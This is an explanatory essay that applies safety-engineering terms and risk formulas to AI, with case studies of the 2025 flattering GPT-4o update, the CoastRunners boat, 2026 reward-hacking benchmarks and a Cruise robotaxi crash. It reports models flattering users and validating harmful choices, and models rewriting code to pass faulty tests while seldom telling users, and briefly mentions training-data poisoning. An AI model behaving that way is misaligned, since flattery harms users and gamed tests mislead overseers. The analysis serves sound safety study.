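# Failure modes, hazards and threats: three safety-engineering concepts applied to AI systems

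## What the three words mean

Safety engineering is the study of how systems cause accidents and how to build and run them safely. Its practitioners work on lifts, cranes, chemical plants and weapons. AI researchers have adopted much of its vocabulary, including the basic terms failure mode, hazard and threat. A failure mode is a specific way a system can fail to carry out its intended function. A hazard is a source of potential harm. A threat is a hazard with malicious or adversarial intent behind it.

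These definitions follow *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, a textbook by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who treats AI safety as a special case of safety engineering. He borrows general concepts from that field, but thinks the precautions used for aircraft or nuclear weapons cannot simply be copied to AI, since each technology has its own uses and risks.

His first examples of failure modes come from ordinary machines. A leaking valve stops the rest of a system from working, a flat tyre keeps a car from driving properly, and a lost internet connection drops a video call. His two examples for AI are a system that pursues the wrong goals and a system that pursues a simplified goal as efficiently as it can, with no regard for side effects.

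In his valve example, the leaking substance is a hazard if it is flammable, because it could catch fire. Stray electrical wires and broken glass are also hazards. His AI example is a rapidly changing environment, or distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. A model may behave unpredictably in conditions its training did not cover.

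Hendrycks's examples of threats are a hacker who tries to exploit a system's weakness to get sensitive data, and a hostile nation that acquires more sophisticated weapons. The AI example is a person who deliberately contaminates training data to give the model a hidden malicious function that causes it to make harmful decisions. A threat actor is the person, group or other agent that carries out a threat.

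Suppose three people inspect a leaking valve in a paint factory. The reliability engineer looks for ways the valve can fail and records a failure mode, the leak at the seal. The safety officer looks for what can hurt somebody and records a hazard, the flammable vapour in the pump room. The head of security looks for who might want a fire and records a threat, a dismissed employee who still has a key and could loosen the fitting. All three may be right, but the engineer will ask for a better seal, the safety officer for ventilation, and the head of security for a new lock.

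The labels can overlap. Rausand (2011), in *Risk Assessment*, treats the possibility of technical failure as a special category of hazard. Which label applies largely depends on how much the analyst counts as "the system". A leak is a product failure to the valve's maker, while the manager of a factory sees a valve that may leak as one more source of danger. Hendrycks's categories overlap in the same way. He lists AIs with wrong goals as a failure mode, and a few pages later his example of a hazard is proxy gaming, in which an AI over-optimises an imperfect stand-in for what its designers want. He then also calls proxy gaming a "threat", which is a slip by his own definition because nobody in the example intends harm.

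### From fault to harm

A failure can only be judged against a requirement. Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk Assessment*, a set of lecture slides that accompanies Rausand's book, give the example of a water pump that has to deliver between 100 and 110 litres a minute. Outside that interval the pump has failed, even if it still delivers water. The failure mode is the particular way in which it misses the requirement. Haugen and Rausand concede that their formal definition of the term "is not totally clear", but a water tap illustrates the idea. Refusing to open, refusing to close, dripping, leaking from the seals and running too hot are all separate failure modes. It is much harder to specify a requirement this precisely for a chatbot, and people who disagree about whether an AI system has failed often disagree about the requirement.

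A failure usually results from a fault. *Definitions and Terminology*, a chapter on system safety terms, uses the word for something that engineers regard as anomalous or out of specification and that brought about a failure, normally together with other conditions. A fault can also be dormant, meaning that it hasn't caused anything yet.

In the paint factory, corrosion might eat into the valve's seal. Haugen and Rausand would call the corrosion a failure mechanism, the physical process that leads to failure. The worn seal is a fault, which may have no consequences for months. The valve fails when fluid leaks out. Flammable fluid is now where it can burn, which is a state, not yet an event. A spark from a motor is what Haugen and Rausand call the triggering event. The fire is the hazardous event, and the burns of the people beside it are the harm.

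Exposure and vulnerability enter near the end of this sequence. Exposure is how much people or assets are in contact with a hazard. If the pump room is empty, the fire burns nobody. Vulnerability is a weakness that lets a hazard or a threat actor do damage. A worker in a cotton shirt is more vulnerable to the fire than one in a flame-resistant suit. In computer security, the word usually means a weakness earlier in the sequence that lets an attacker in. Haugen and Rausand define it that way too, so they would call the pump room's unlocked door a vulnerability.

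The order can vary. In the crane example that Haugen and Rausand also draw, the hazard is present from the start, and somebody is exposed to it while the crane is working as it should. A rupture comes next, then the accident, meaning damage to people, the environment or material assets. The failure releases a danger that was already there, whereas in the paint factory it moves the danger to a new place. Where to place the hazardous event in the sequence is also partly a matter of choice. They describe it as the first significant deviation from the normal situation, and a strict reader could say that in the paint factory this was the leak, not the fire.

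Real accidents are also messier than any single sequence. *Definitions and Terminology* calls the phrase "causal chain" misleading because the causes of an accident mostly form a network, which includes standing conditions as well as events. The chapter uses a counterfactual test to decide what belongs in the network: one thing is a necessary causal factor of another if both happened and the later one would not have happened without the earlier. The spark, the worn seal and the rota that put two people in the pump room that afternoon all pass this test. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, a forerunner of the textbook, object for similar reasons to the search for one "root cause". Complex systems have feedback loops, and some causes are indirect, such as pressure to produce or managers who ignore warnings. They prefer to ask how each factor contributed.

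The simple sequence still helps distinguish the three words. The counterfactual test is also useful in practice, because if every one of those factors was necessary for the death, removing any one of them would have prevented it.

### Failures that hurt nobody, and hazards with nothing broken

A dropped video call is a failure, but it usually does no harm. Engineers sometimes design systems to fail harmlessly. Hendrycks describes the brakes of a lift as a fail-safe, a feature that keeps a system safe even when it fails. The tension in the cables holds the brakes open, so if the cables break, the brakes clamp on to the rails and the cabin should stay where it is. The lift has then failed as transport, but the passengers are unhurt.

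One part can have a harmless failure mode and a dangerous one. If a motor's switch sticks open, the motor never starts, but if it sticks closed, an operator cannot stop the motor. A count of how often the switch fails would not distinguish between the two.

Danger without failure is just as common. Rausand's examples of hazards include ice on a sidewalk, exposure to asbestos and drunk driving. An icy sidewalk has no broken component, and a drunk driver's car may work perfectly. An analyst who examines a system by asking how each part could break will miss all of these hazards.

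A hazard may also threaten nobody at the moment. Hendrycks gives the example of a shark, which is a hazard but poses no risk if no one goes into the water, because no one is exposed to it. He therefore insists that a hazard does not automatically amount to a risk.

A threat can also exist without a failure. James P. Anderson Co.'s *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980), a contractor's study of how to detect the abuse of computer systems, includes a category for legitimate users who misuse their access. Such a user can steal data while the password check, the access rules and the rest of the computer work as specified. According to the study, no detection method would catch small amounts of this misuse, because it looks like the user's ordinary work.

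### Where the words come from

The three terms grew up in separate lines of work, and their histories explain some of the friction between them.

"Failure mode" comes from the reliability analysis of military equipment. The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) defines a failure mode as the way a failure is observed, which generally includes how it occurs and how it affects the equipment. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list the failure modes of each part or function, trace their effects up to the whole system, and classify them by severity. The standard uses separate terms for enemy action. A "threat mechanism" is a means of producing damage in a man-made hostile environment, and analysts study the resulting "damage modes" in a separate exercise. The standard also excludes software, so listing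 the failure modes of an AI model takes the term well beyond its original use.

"Hazard" comes from system safety, the discipline of finding and controlling a system's dangers over its whole life. The Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1977), successor to a 1969 standard, defined a hazard as an existing or potential condition that can result in a mishap. In its example, fuel in an undesired location is a hazard, "whereas the fuel itself is not". Hendrycks would disagree, since he counts a flammable substance as a hazard because of what it could do. The two views differ less in practice. Hendrycks adds that a hazard poses no risk until someone comes into contact with it, which is most of the Department's point, and in later guidance the Department tells engineers to consider a different material as well as a tighter tank. Still, an engineer who followed the 1977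 wording strictly would focus on where the fuel is, while one who followed Hendrycks's would ask whether the plant needs fuel at all.

"Threat" was in use in computer security by 1970. *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (Ware, 1970), a report on protecting classified information in shared computers, lists a section on threats to system security in its table of contents (Defense Science Board, 1970). A 1980 study by James P. Anderson Co. defined a threat as the possibility of a deliberate, unauthorised attempt to access or manipulate information, or to make a system unreliable or unusable. It defined an attack as the execution of a specific plan to carry out a threat, and a penetration as a successful attack. The study used "risk" only for accidents, such as the exposure of information through a hardware malfunction or a badly designed program.

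All of these lines of work treated accidents and attacks separately. In 1977 the Department of Defense defined a mishap as an unplanned event, so a condition that only a saboteur could exploit does not fit the definition of a hazard well. Hendrycks brings accidents and attacks together by treating every threat as a kind of hazard. Haugen and Rausand do the same: "A threat is a hazard, but a hazard need not be a threat." However, they are less strict about intent than Hendrycks and count any potential cause of an incident as a threat. Their account of the threat actor, which they call the threat agent, is more useful here because analysts can use it to examine intention, capacity and opportunity, which have no counterpart in a hazard such as a corroding seal.

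### Two equations for risk

Risk is the probability of harm combined with its severity. Hendrycks gives the classic formula:

Risk(hazard) = P(hazard) × severity(hazard)

Here P is the probability that an accident will occur, and severity is the amount of harm if it does. In his example, a volcano poses little risk if it is likely to erupt but stands in uninhabited country, or if it stands beside a city but is likely to stay dormant. He calculates the total risk of a system by multiplying probability by severity for each hazard and adding the results. *Definitions and Terminology* traces the idea to a 1711 paper by the mathematician Abraham De Moivre, who defined risk as an expected value, meaning the average loss with each possible outcome weighted by its probability.

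Hendrycks points out that, under this formula, demonstrating a potentially catastrophic AI hazard does not by itself imply a high risk. An AI system's ability to seize control of critical infrastructure bears on severity, but an estimate of the risk also needs the probability that the system will try. In his terms, an assessor has to look at propensities as well as capabilities.

Reliability alone doesn't measure risk, because risk also depends on how much harm a failure causes. Reliability engineers count "nines". A system that gets 99.9% of its decisions right has three nines of reliability and makes, on average, one mistake in a thousand decisions. The number of nines is k = −log₁₀(1 − p), where p is the probability of success. A game-playing AI and a self-driving car may both have three nines, but a mistake by the game player loses a game, while a mistake by the car can kill someone.

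When more is known about who is in danger, Hendrycks splits risk into four factors and sums over every hazardous event h:

Risk = Σ P(h) × severity(h) × exposure(h) × vulnerability(h)

He uses a slippery floor to explain the factors. Probability is the chance that a person walking on the floor will fall, and it rises with the slipperiness. Exposure grows with the number of people who cross the floor and the time it stays wet. Severity depends on the floor, since falling on marble hurts more than falling on carpet. Vulnerability depends on the person who falls, for example on her age and bone density. Exposure and probability matter before the accident, while severity and vulnerability matter during it.

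Hendrycks warns that this equation is meant to convey a relationship "rather than being mathematically rigorous". Raising any factor raises the risk, lowering any factor lowers it, and if one factor is zero then so is the risk from that hazard. Hendrycks and Mazeika are equally cautious about their own version, Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability, in which the multiplication sign "merely indicates interaction". The caution makes sense because bone density is not a number between zero and one, and floor hardness has no natural unit that would make the product a number of broken hips. Some versions also divide by the ability to cope, meaning how well the victims can recover. If nobody could recover, as in an existential catastrophe, that division makes the risk astronomically large or infinite, so the formula then expresses a priority rather than a calculated amount of risk.

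### The leaking valve in numbers

With well-chosen quantities the product can still be a real expected value. Suppose, with invented figures, that the valve in the paint factory leaks in 1 year in 100. A leak ignites 1 time in 20. Two people are nearby a quarter of the time, and if there is a fire while they are there, each has an even chance of dying. The expected toll is

0.01 × 0.05 × 0.25 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.000125 deaths a year.

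Multiplying the first two numbers gives 0.0005 fires a year, or one every 2,000 years. People are in the room during a quarter of the fires, so a fire with people present happens once every 8,000 years, and on average it kills one of the two. A company with 8,000 identical valves should expect about one death a year.

Of the four factors, probability combines the chances of a leak and of ignition, and exposure combines the quarter of the time and the two people. The even chance of dying combines severity and vulnerability, because it depends on both how fierce the fire is and what the workers are wearing. Separating those two factors would require more data.

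The calculation is exact only if each number holds under the conditions that the earlier numbers describe. The 0.25 has to be the share of *fires* at which people are present, which an ordinary rota may not show. If two fitters always come to repair a leak, and it ignites while they are working, the correct figure is 1, and the toll is four times as high, at 0.0005 deaths a year. *Definitions and Terminology* calls the independence assumptions behind such engineering estimates "often unrealistic". They fail completely when there is an attacker, who can choose to strike when the room is full.

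An average also doesn't show how the outcomes are distributed. A fire kills both workers a quarter of the time if their fates are independent, but half the time if they always live or die together. The expected toll is one death in either case. The fire would also destroy equipment, and the chapter does not require lost equipment and lost lives to be measured in the same unit. Risk can be a list with a separate entry for each kind of harm.

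The measures below show how a change to one number changes the result, again with invented figures.

| Measure | Factor | Change | Deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | | | 0.000125 |
| Replace seals before they wear out | Probability (leak) | 0.01 to 0.005 | 0.0000625 |
| Remove sparks and hot surfaces | Probability (ignition) | 0.05 to 0.01 | 0.000025 |
| Move the work station further away | Exposure | 0.25 to 0.05 | 0.000025 |
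| Keep less fluid in the pipe, for a smaller fire | Severity | 0.5 to 0.25 | 0.0000625 |
| Issue flame-resistant suits | Vulnerability | 0.5 to 0.2 | 0.00005 |
| Switch to a fluid that cannot burn | Probability (ignition) | 0.05 to 0 | 0 |

Only the new seals make the valve more reliable. The other measures make the factory safer even though the valve still leaks once in a hundred years. A team that worked only from a list of failure modes might never have considered moving the work station. The measure in the last row removes only the risk of fire, and a nonflammable fluid may still be poisonous.

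Safety engineers do not treat the measures as interchangeable, even though halving any one factor has the same effect in the arithmetic. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the successor to its standards of the 1960s and 1970s, ranks them from most to least effective: removing the hazard through the choice of design or material, changing the design to reduce the hazard, adding engineered devices that interrupt the accident, adding warning devices, and using signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. Where a mishap could kill, the Department advises against relying on the last group alone. By that advice, the factory should not rely only on the suits, whatever the number in the right-hand column.

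Hendrycks applies the same scheme to research on AI. Work on robustness makes models less vulnerable to attack. Monitoring, which includes tools that flag anomalous behaviour, reduces exposure, and work on control lowers the probability and severity of the damage a model could do. The scheme fits AI less closely than it fits the factory. A monitor's alarm reduces exposure only if somebody acts on it, and it does so by shortening the time people spend relying on a system that has gone wrong, rather than by moving them out of the room.

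## Goal misspecification as a failure mode: the flattering ChatGPT update of 2025

Goal misspecification means training or instructing a system towards a target that differs from what its designers want. A well-documented case occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the new version flattered its users.

AI researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item on the update, cites a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger when asked by a user who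 was pretending to have an eating disorder. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation of the episode.

### How the reward changed

To train a chat model, OpenAI starts with a model already trained on a large body of data and fine-tunes it on examples of ideal responses. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI rates them with several reward signals, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The criteria include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The relative weights of the signals shape the model's final behaviour.

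The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes rate agreeable answers more highly, so the new signal probably added to the sycophancy.

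An invented example shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan. A frank reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. The total reward is

reward = a × primary + b × thumbs

where a and b are the weights. Flattery earns more as soon as b exceeds three quarters of a.

| Weights | a | b | Frank reply | Flattering reply |
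|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1 | 0.5 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Thumbs signal counts for more | 1 | 0.65 | 1.125 | 1.085 |
| Primary signal counts for less | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Both changes | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.965 | 0.985 |

If an engineer tested either change alone, the frank reply would still score higher. With both changes, the flattering reply scores 0.02 higher, and training on a small but consistent advantage can make a model flatter users routinely.

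### What the tests missed

Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated evaluations and safety checks, had experts talk to the model, and gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions on real traffic. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the A/B test users seemed to like the model. Some of the experts said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but no evaluation in the launch process tracked it. The company weighed the experts' unease against the good results from the evaluations and A/B test, and decided to launch.

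The A/B test was weak evidence because it relied on the same kind of information as the new reward signal. A model that has learned to please users will do well in a test of whether users are pleased. The safety evaluations could block a launch, but OpenAI says they focused mostly on direct harm by a malicious user. In safety-engineering terms, the strictest checks mainly covered threats, so they were poorly suited to catching a failure that involved no attacker.

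OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made it clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to quickly limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to block a launch over bad behaviour even when the A/B results look good. In *2nd May 2025*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) compared the company's second, longer explanation to a good postmortem of an outage, except that the fault was in a chatbot's personality.

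### How optimising a proxy separates it from the goal

A thumbs-up is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a goal that is hard to measure. OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to help people, and people tend to approve of answers that help them. *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* explains why such a link can break, using the term "optimisation pressure" for the total effort put into raising a proxy. Under light pressure, the easiest way to earn approval may be to answer better. Once the model has made the easy improvements, much of the remaining approval may come from telling people what they want to hear, and further training then raises the score while the answers get worse. Goodhart's law is the general principle that a statistical link tends to collapse once somebody uses it as a means of control.

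People who give feedback can also judge only what they see. In one experiment that Hendrycks describes, researchers trained a simulated claw to grasp a ball by asking people which of two video clips looked closer to a grasp. The claw learned to hover between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the ball. ChatGPT users similarly rate advice when they read it, usually before they can know whether it was any good. In its first explanation, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

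A better proxy helps, but there is a mathematical limit to how safe it can be. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* calls a pair of reward functions unhackable if raising the expected score on one can never lower it on the other. The paper proves that, over the set of all stochastic policies (strategies that may choose actions at random), two reward functions that rank strategies differently can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, and therefore useless as a target. This shows that a harmful way to raise the score exists, but not that training will find it. When the set of strategies is finite, there are unhackable pairs in which neither function is constant. In practice, much depends on how hard the system searches and which strategies it can reach.

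### The boat that would not race

The classic example of proxy gaming comes from CoastRunners, a computer game in which players race boats and earn points by hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an AI agent that the company trained to maximise its score in the game. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

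DeepMind (2020) traces the CoastRunners failure to the game's points, which served as shaping rewards. An agent receives such rewards on the way to a goal to make learning easier. They are guaranteed to leave the best strategy unchanged if they are "potential-based". In the simplest version, ignoring any discount for later rewards, every position s has a fixed value Φ(s), and a move from s to s′ earns Φ(s′) − Φ(s). A boat that circles back to its starting point then earns a total of zero. In CoastRunners the targets reappeared, so the boat earned more points on every lap.

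The boat and the chatbot have the same failure mode, since training pushed both towards a score that did not match the goal. The boat failed more completely, because it never finished the course, whereas ChatGPT still gave many useful answers. Yet OpenAI could call the boat's behaviour "harmless and amusing" because nobody was exposed to it. The risk equation therefore gives almost zero for the boat, even though its failure was nearly certain. The figure for ChatGPT is much larger because it had 500 million users, although the failure affected only some of their conversations.

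Clark and Amodei suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from going in circles. They were probably right, because anyone watching the boat can see that it isn't racing. In the ChatGPT update nine years later, human feedback was itself the flawed proxy, and the people giving it could not see the result as easily.

### Reward hacking in newer models

Reward hacking is when a system exploits the way its work is scored instead of doing the work. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (October 2026) compared models' answers about shortcuts with their behavior. Each model first answered 200 written dilemmas in which it could endorse a shortcut, then attempted 120 programming tasks that it could not complete honestly because a faulty test contradicted the instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol endorsed no shortcuts in the dilemmas but cheated in 103 of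 the 120 tasks, every time by rewriting its solution to pass the faulty test. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in their combined 240 attempts and reported the faulty test in 238 of them.

GPT-5.6 Sol clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 19 of the 103 cases. If it had done so more often, there would be a stronger case that rewriting the solution was obedience, since a programmer might take the test as the real requirement.

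*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) looked for a link between reinforcement learning and reward hacking. The benchmark gives models office-like computing tasks that can be solved honestly or by taking shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. It uses fixed rules to check the logs for signs of cheating. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and initial training, but V3 then learned mainly from examples and R1-Zero from reinforcement learning. V3 took shortcuts in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%.

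This fits the idea that optimisation pressure makes a proxy diverge from the goal, but the two models differ in all of their later training, so the comparison can't isolate reinforcement learning as the cause. The direction of the result is also more reliable than the exact percentages. Thaman describes ten instances per family of six-step tasks, and those 60 scored steps can't produce the 0.4% reported for V3 in one family unless the figure includes further runs. Encouragingly, stricter checks and tighter limits on file access cut the average cheating rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, with almost no loss of successful work.

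Measured rates of cheating vary widely with the test. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, found a rate of 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model in the same line that never cheated in the October study. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026), twelve models playing text games averaged 17.2%. In a separate experiment with five models, most cheated more as the games got harder. The rates also show no steady trend over time. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) reports a rise from 1.92% for GPT-5.1 to 68.27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, in tests whose conditions were not fully equal, and then a fall with the release of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

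Cheating also distorts measurements of what models can do. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run in the same set-up. METR estimates how long a task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measuring length by the time a human would need. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that the estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Cheating in a sealed test environment does little harm beyond distorting the measurement, but in July 2026 AI agents pursuing a test score attacked a real company.

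### An FMEA of the update

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is the standard way to identify and record such failures before they happen. An analyst takes one function at a time and asks how it could fail, why, with what effect, and which checks would catch the failure before it affected anyone. The analyst then scores severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10. A high detection score means existing checks would probably miss the problem.

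The table applies the method to two forms of ChatGPT's flattery. The scores are illustrative and do not come from OpenAI.

| Entry | Flattery about work | Flattery about a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Help a user improve her writing | Help a user make a safe choice |
| Failure mode | Praises a weak story | Endorses a plan to stop medical treatment |
| Cause | Reward signals favour agreement | Reward signals favour agreement |
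| Effect | She submits a weak story | She becomes seriously ill |
| Existing checks | Evaluations, expert testing, A/B test | Evaluations, expert testing, A/B test |
| Severity | 3 | 9 |
| Occurrence | 6 | 2 |
| Detection | 3 | 3 |
| Product | 54 | 54 |

Engineers traditionally multiplied the three scores to get a "risk priority number" and dealt with the highest numbers first. Here a rejected story and a serious illness get the same priority, because 3 × 6 × 3 and 9 × 2 × 3 both equal 54.

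The scores are ranks, and multiplying ranks has no clear meaning. Nobody has established that a severity of 9 is three times as bad as a severity of 3. If the team had given the illness a severity of 8, its product would be 48 and the story would come first, but a severity of 10 would raise the product to 60 and put the illness first. Scores of 8, 9 and 10 all rank the illness as more severe than the rejected story, so the order of priority depends on an arbitrary choice of number. The leaking valve example multiplied probabilities and expected deaths, which does have a clear meaning. Multiplying ranks also hides distinctions, because the 1,000 possible combinations of scores give only 120 different products, and 15 of those combinations give 54.

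Carmakers, who use FMEA heavily, have moved away from the risk priority number, the product of the severity, occurrence and detection scores. A 2009 standard from SAE International, an engineering association, already played down fixed thresholds for it. In 2019 the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG) and its German counterpart, the VDA, published a joint handbook, which AIAG (2019) announced as the first international guide to FMEA. In their slides, AIAG and VDA (2019) criticise the number for weighting every factor equally. VDA QMC (2023), the VDA's quality management centre, confirms that an "action priority" replaces it. The team looks up its combination of scores in a table to get a high, medium or low priority. According to Relyence's *FMEA AP (Action Priority)*, a software vendor's guide, the table emphasises severity most, then occurrence, then detection. For a high priority,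 the team has to recommend an action or document why its existing controls are good enough.

The new system still depends on accurate scores, and the example's detection score of 3 is too low. A team that trusted its evaluations might have chosen 3 in early April 2025, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so 9 would have been more accurate. The row for existing checks may be the most useful part of the exercise, because an analyst who had to name a test for flattering answers would have found only general tests.

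### Does FMEA suit AI at all?

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who wrote for the security firm Trail of Bits, argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) that AI researchers were wrong to borrow FMEA. She says the method belongs to hardware, where parts fail at random and engineers can measure how often. Software failures are systematic, meaning that they follow from the design and only a change to the design or a similar factor removes them. She adds that focusing on parts misses failures that emerge from the system as a whole.

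The GPT-4o update illustrates both points. If a factory has 8,000 valves, one may leak while the others hold, and a mechanic can replace the leaking one. Every ChatGPT user who received the update had the same flawed model, and the remedy was to withdraw it. An occurrence score of 2 is therefore hard to interpret, because it could refer to the chance that a release has the flaw or to the share of conversations in which the flaw appears. Researchers can measure that share, but the benchmark results above show how much such rates depend on the tasks they choose. Khlaaf's concern about emergent failures is the more serious one for OpenAI. Each change looked beneficial on its own, so an analyst who assessed each in a separate row could have approved them all.

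Other researchers think the method can still be useful. Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, argue that AI needs the analytical grounding of safety engineering because its models, their surroundings and society affect one another. They examine FMEA together with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which looks for unsafe states of the whole system and doesn't rely on failure rates. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023) considers using both methods in the development of text-to-image models, and cites earlier proposals to use FMEA for internal audits, unfair outcomes and "social failure modes". Microsoft has also listed AI failure modes. *Safety*, a textbook chapter on software with machine-learning components, recommends asking how each model's predictions could be wrong and what hazards could follow, which doesn't require a failure rate.

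Khlaaf accepts FMEA as one part of a wider assessment, so the disagreement is narrower than it first appears. Her objection is strong against the occurrence score and any calculation that uses it, but weaker against the list of failures, as long as the analyst organises that list by function. An analyst who listed "gives honest advice" as a function could have identified flattery as a way for it to fail without foreseeing which mixture of reward signals would produce it.

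### Failure mode, hazard or threat?

Hendrycks's textbook uses all three terms for proxy gaming. It calls proxy gaming a failure mode in its chapter on single AI systems, and both a hazard and "this threat" in its chapter on safety engineering.

The labels "failure mode" and "hazard" are compatible if they apply at different levels. To the team that trains GPT-4o, flattery is a failure mode, because the model does not do what the team wants. To someone responsible for the people who use ChatGPT, a flattering model is a hazard, just as a leaking valve is a hazard to the manager of the factory where it is installed. *Safety* supports this reading when it says that a model by itself cannot be unsafe, and that danger arises only when software interacts with its environment. The boat's behavior in CoastRunners is a failure at the level of the model that creates no hazard at the level above.

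Levels do not explain everything, however. If OpenAI had wanted only users' approval, the flattering model would have met its requirement and no team would have recorded a failure, but a person in a mental health crisis would have been in the same danger. Khlaaf warns more generally against treating safety as fulfilling a designer's intentions.

Calling proxy gaming a hazard also suggests different remedies. An engineer who sees it as a failure mode will repair the reward signals. Hendrycks, who treats it as a hazard, also proposes monitoring to catch it early, limiting the AI's power, and depending less on AI. Dependence mattered in 2025 because, as OpenAI acknowledged, many people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and this had not been a primary focus of its safety work.

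Calling proxy gaming a threat is harder to defend, because a threat is a hazard with intent to harm, and searching for a high score is different from intending harm. Neither the boat nor GPT-4o had any known aim of hurting anyone, and the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, classes the boat's behaviour as unintentional. The best argument for calling it a threat starts from Hendrycks's own comparison between proxy gaming and adversarial attacks, in which somebody alters an input to make a model err. Both exploit the gap between a proxy and the real goal. A system under strong optimisation pressure also searches for loopholes much as an attacker would, so a designer is wise to assume that it will find them.

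The textbook's wording elsewhere suggests that it uses "threat" loosely. Its chapter on single AI systems concludes that they present "significant and hard-to-mitigate threats" even before one considers misuse, so the word there must mean dangers. The term would fit if a group deliberately pressed thumbs-up on harmful answers to change how the next model behaved. The group would be the threat actor, and the reward signal would be the vulnerability it exploited.

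## Hazards that do not need a broken part: the Cruise robotaxi crash of 2023

A car, like a chatbot, can do harm while all its hardware and code work as built. On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, then set off again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries. Engineers who later examined the car and its records found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed.

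Cruise (2024) released two investigations it had commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose clients were Cruise and General Motors, examined the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent analysed the technical causes. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two timelines and disputes some of the conclusions. Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, advises readers to assume both reports show Cruise in the best possible light.

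### The crash, second by second

At about 9:29 p.m. the Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light on Cyril Magnin Street, about to cross Market Street. After the light turned green, a woman stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. Times below are measured from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

| Time (seconds) | Event | Speed of the Cruise car |
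|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane, facing oncoming traffic | 15 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of the point of impact | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car's software commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
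| 0 | The Cruise car hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her | Slowing |
| 1.78 | It stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | Its software registers a wheel problem and starts a second stop | Slowing |
| 8.8 | It stops for good | 0 |

The Cruise car accelerated the whole time the woman was crossing its lane because its software correctly predicted that she would be gone when it arrived. Koopman still criticises the acceleration, because California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk and a faster car has less time to respond to a surprise. The software also predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it checked those paths only against the Cruise car's own route, not against each other.

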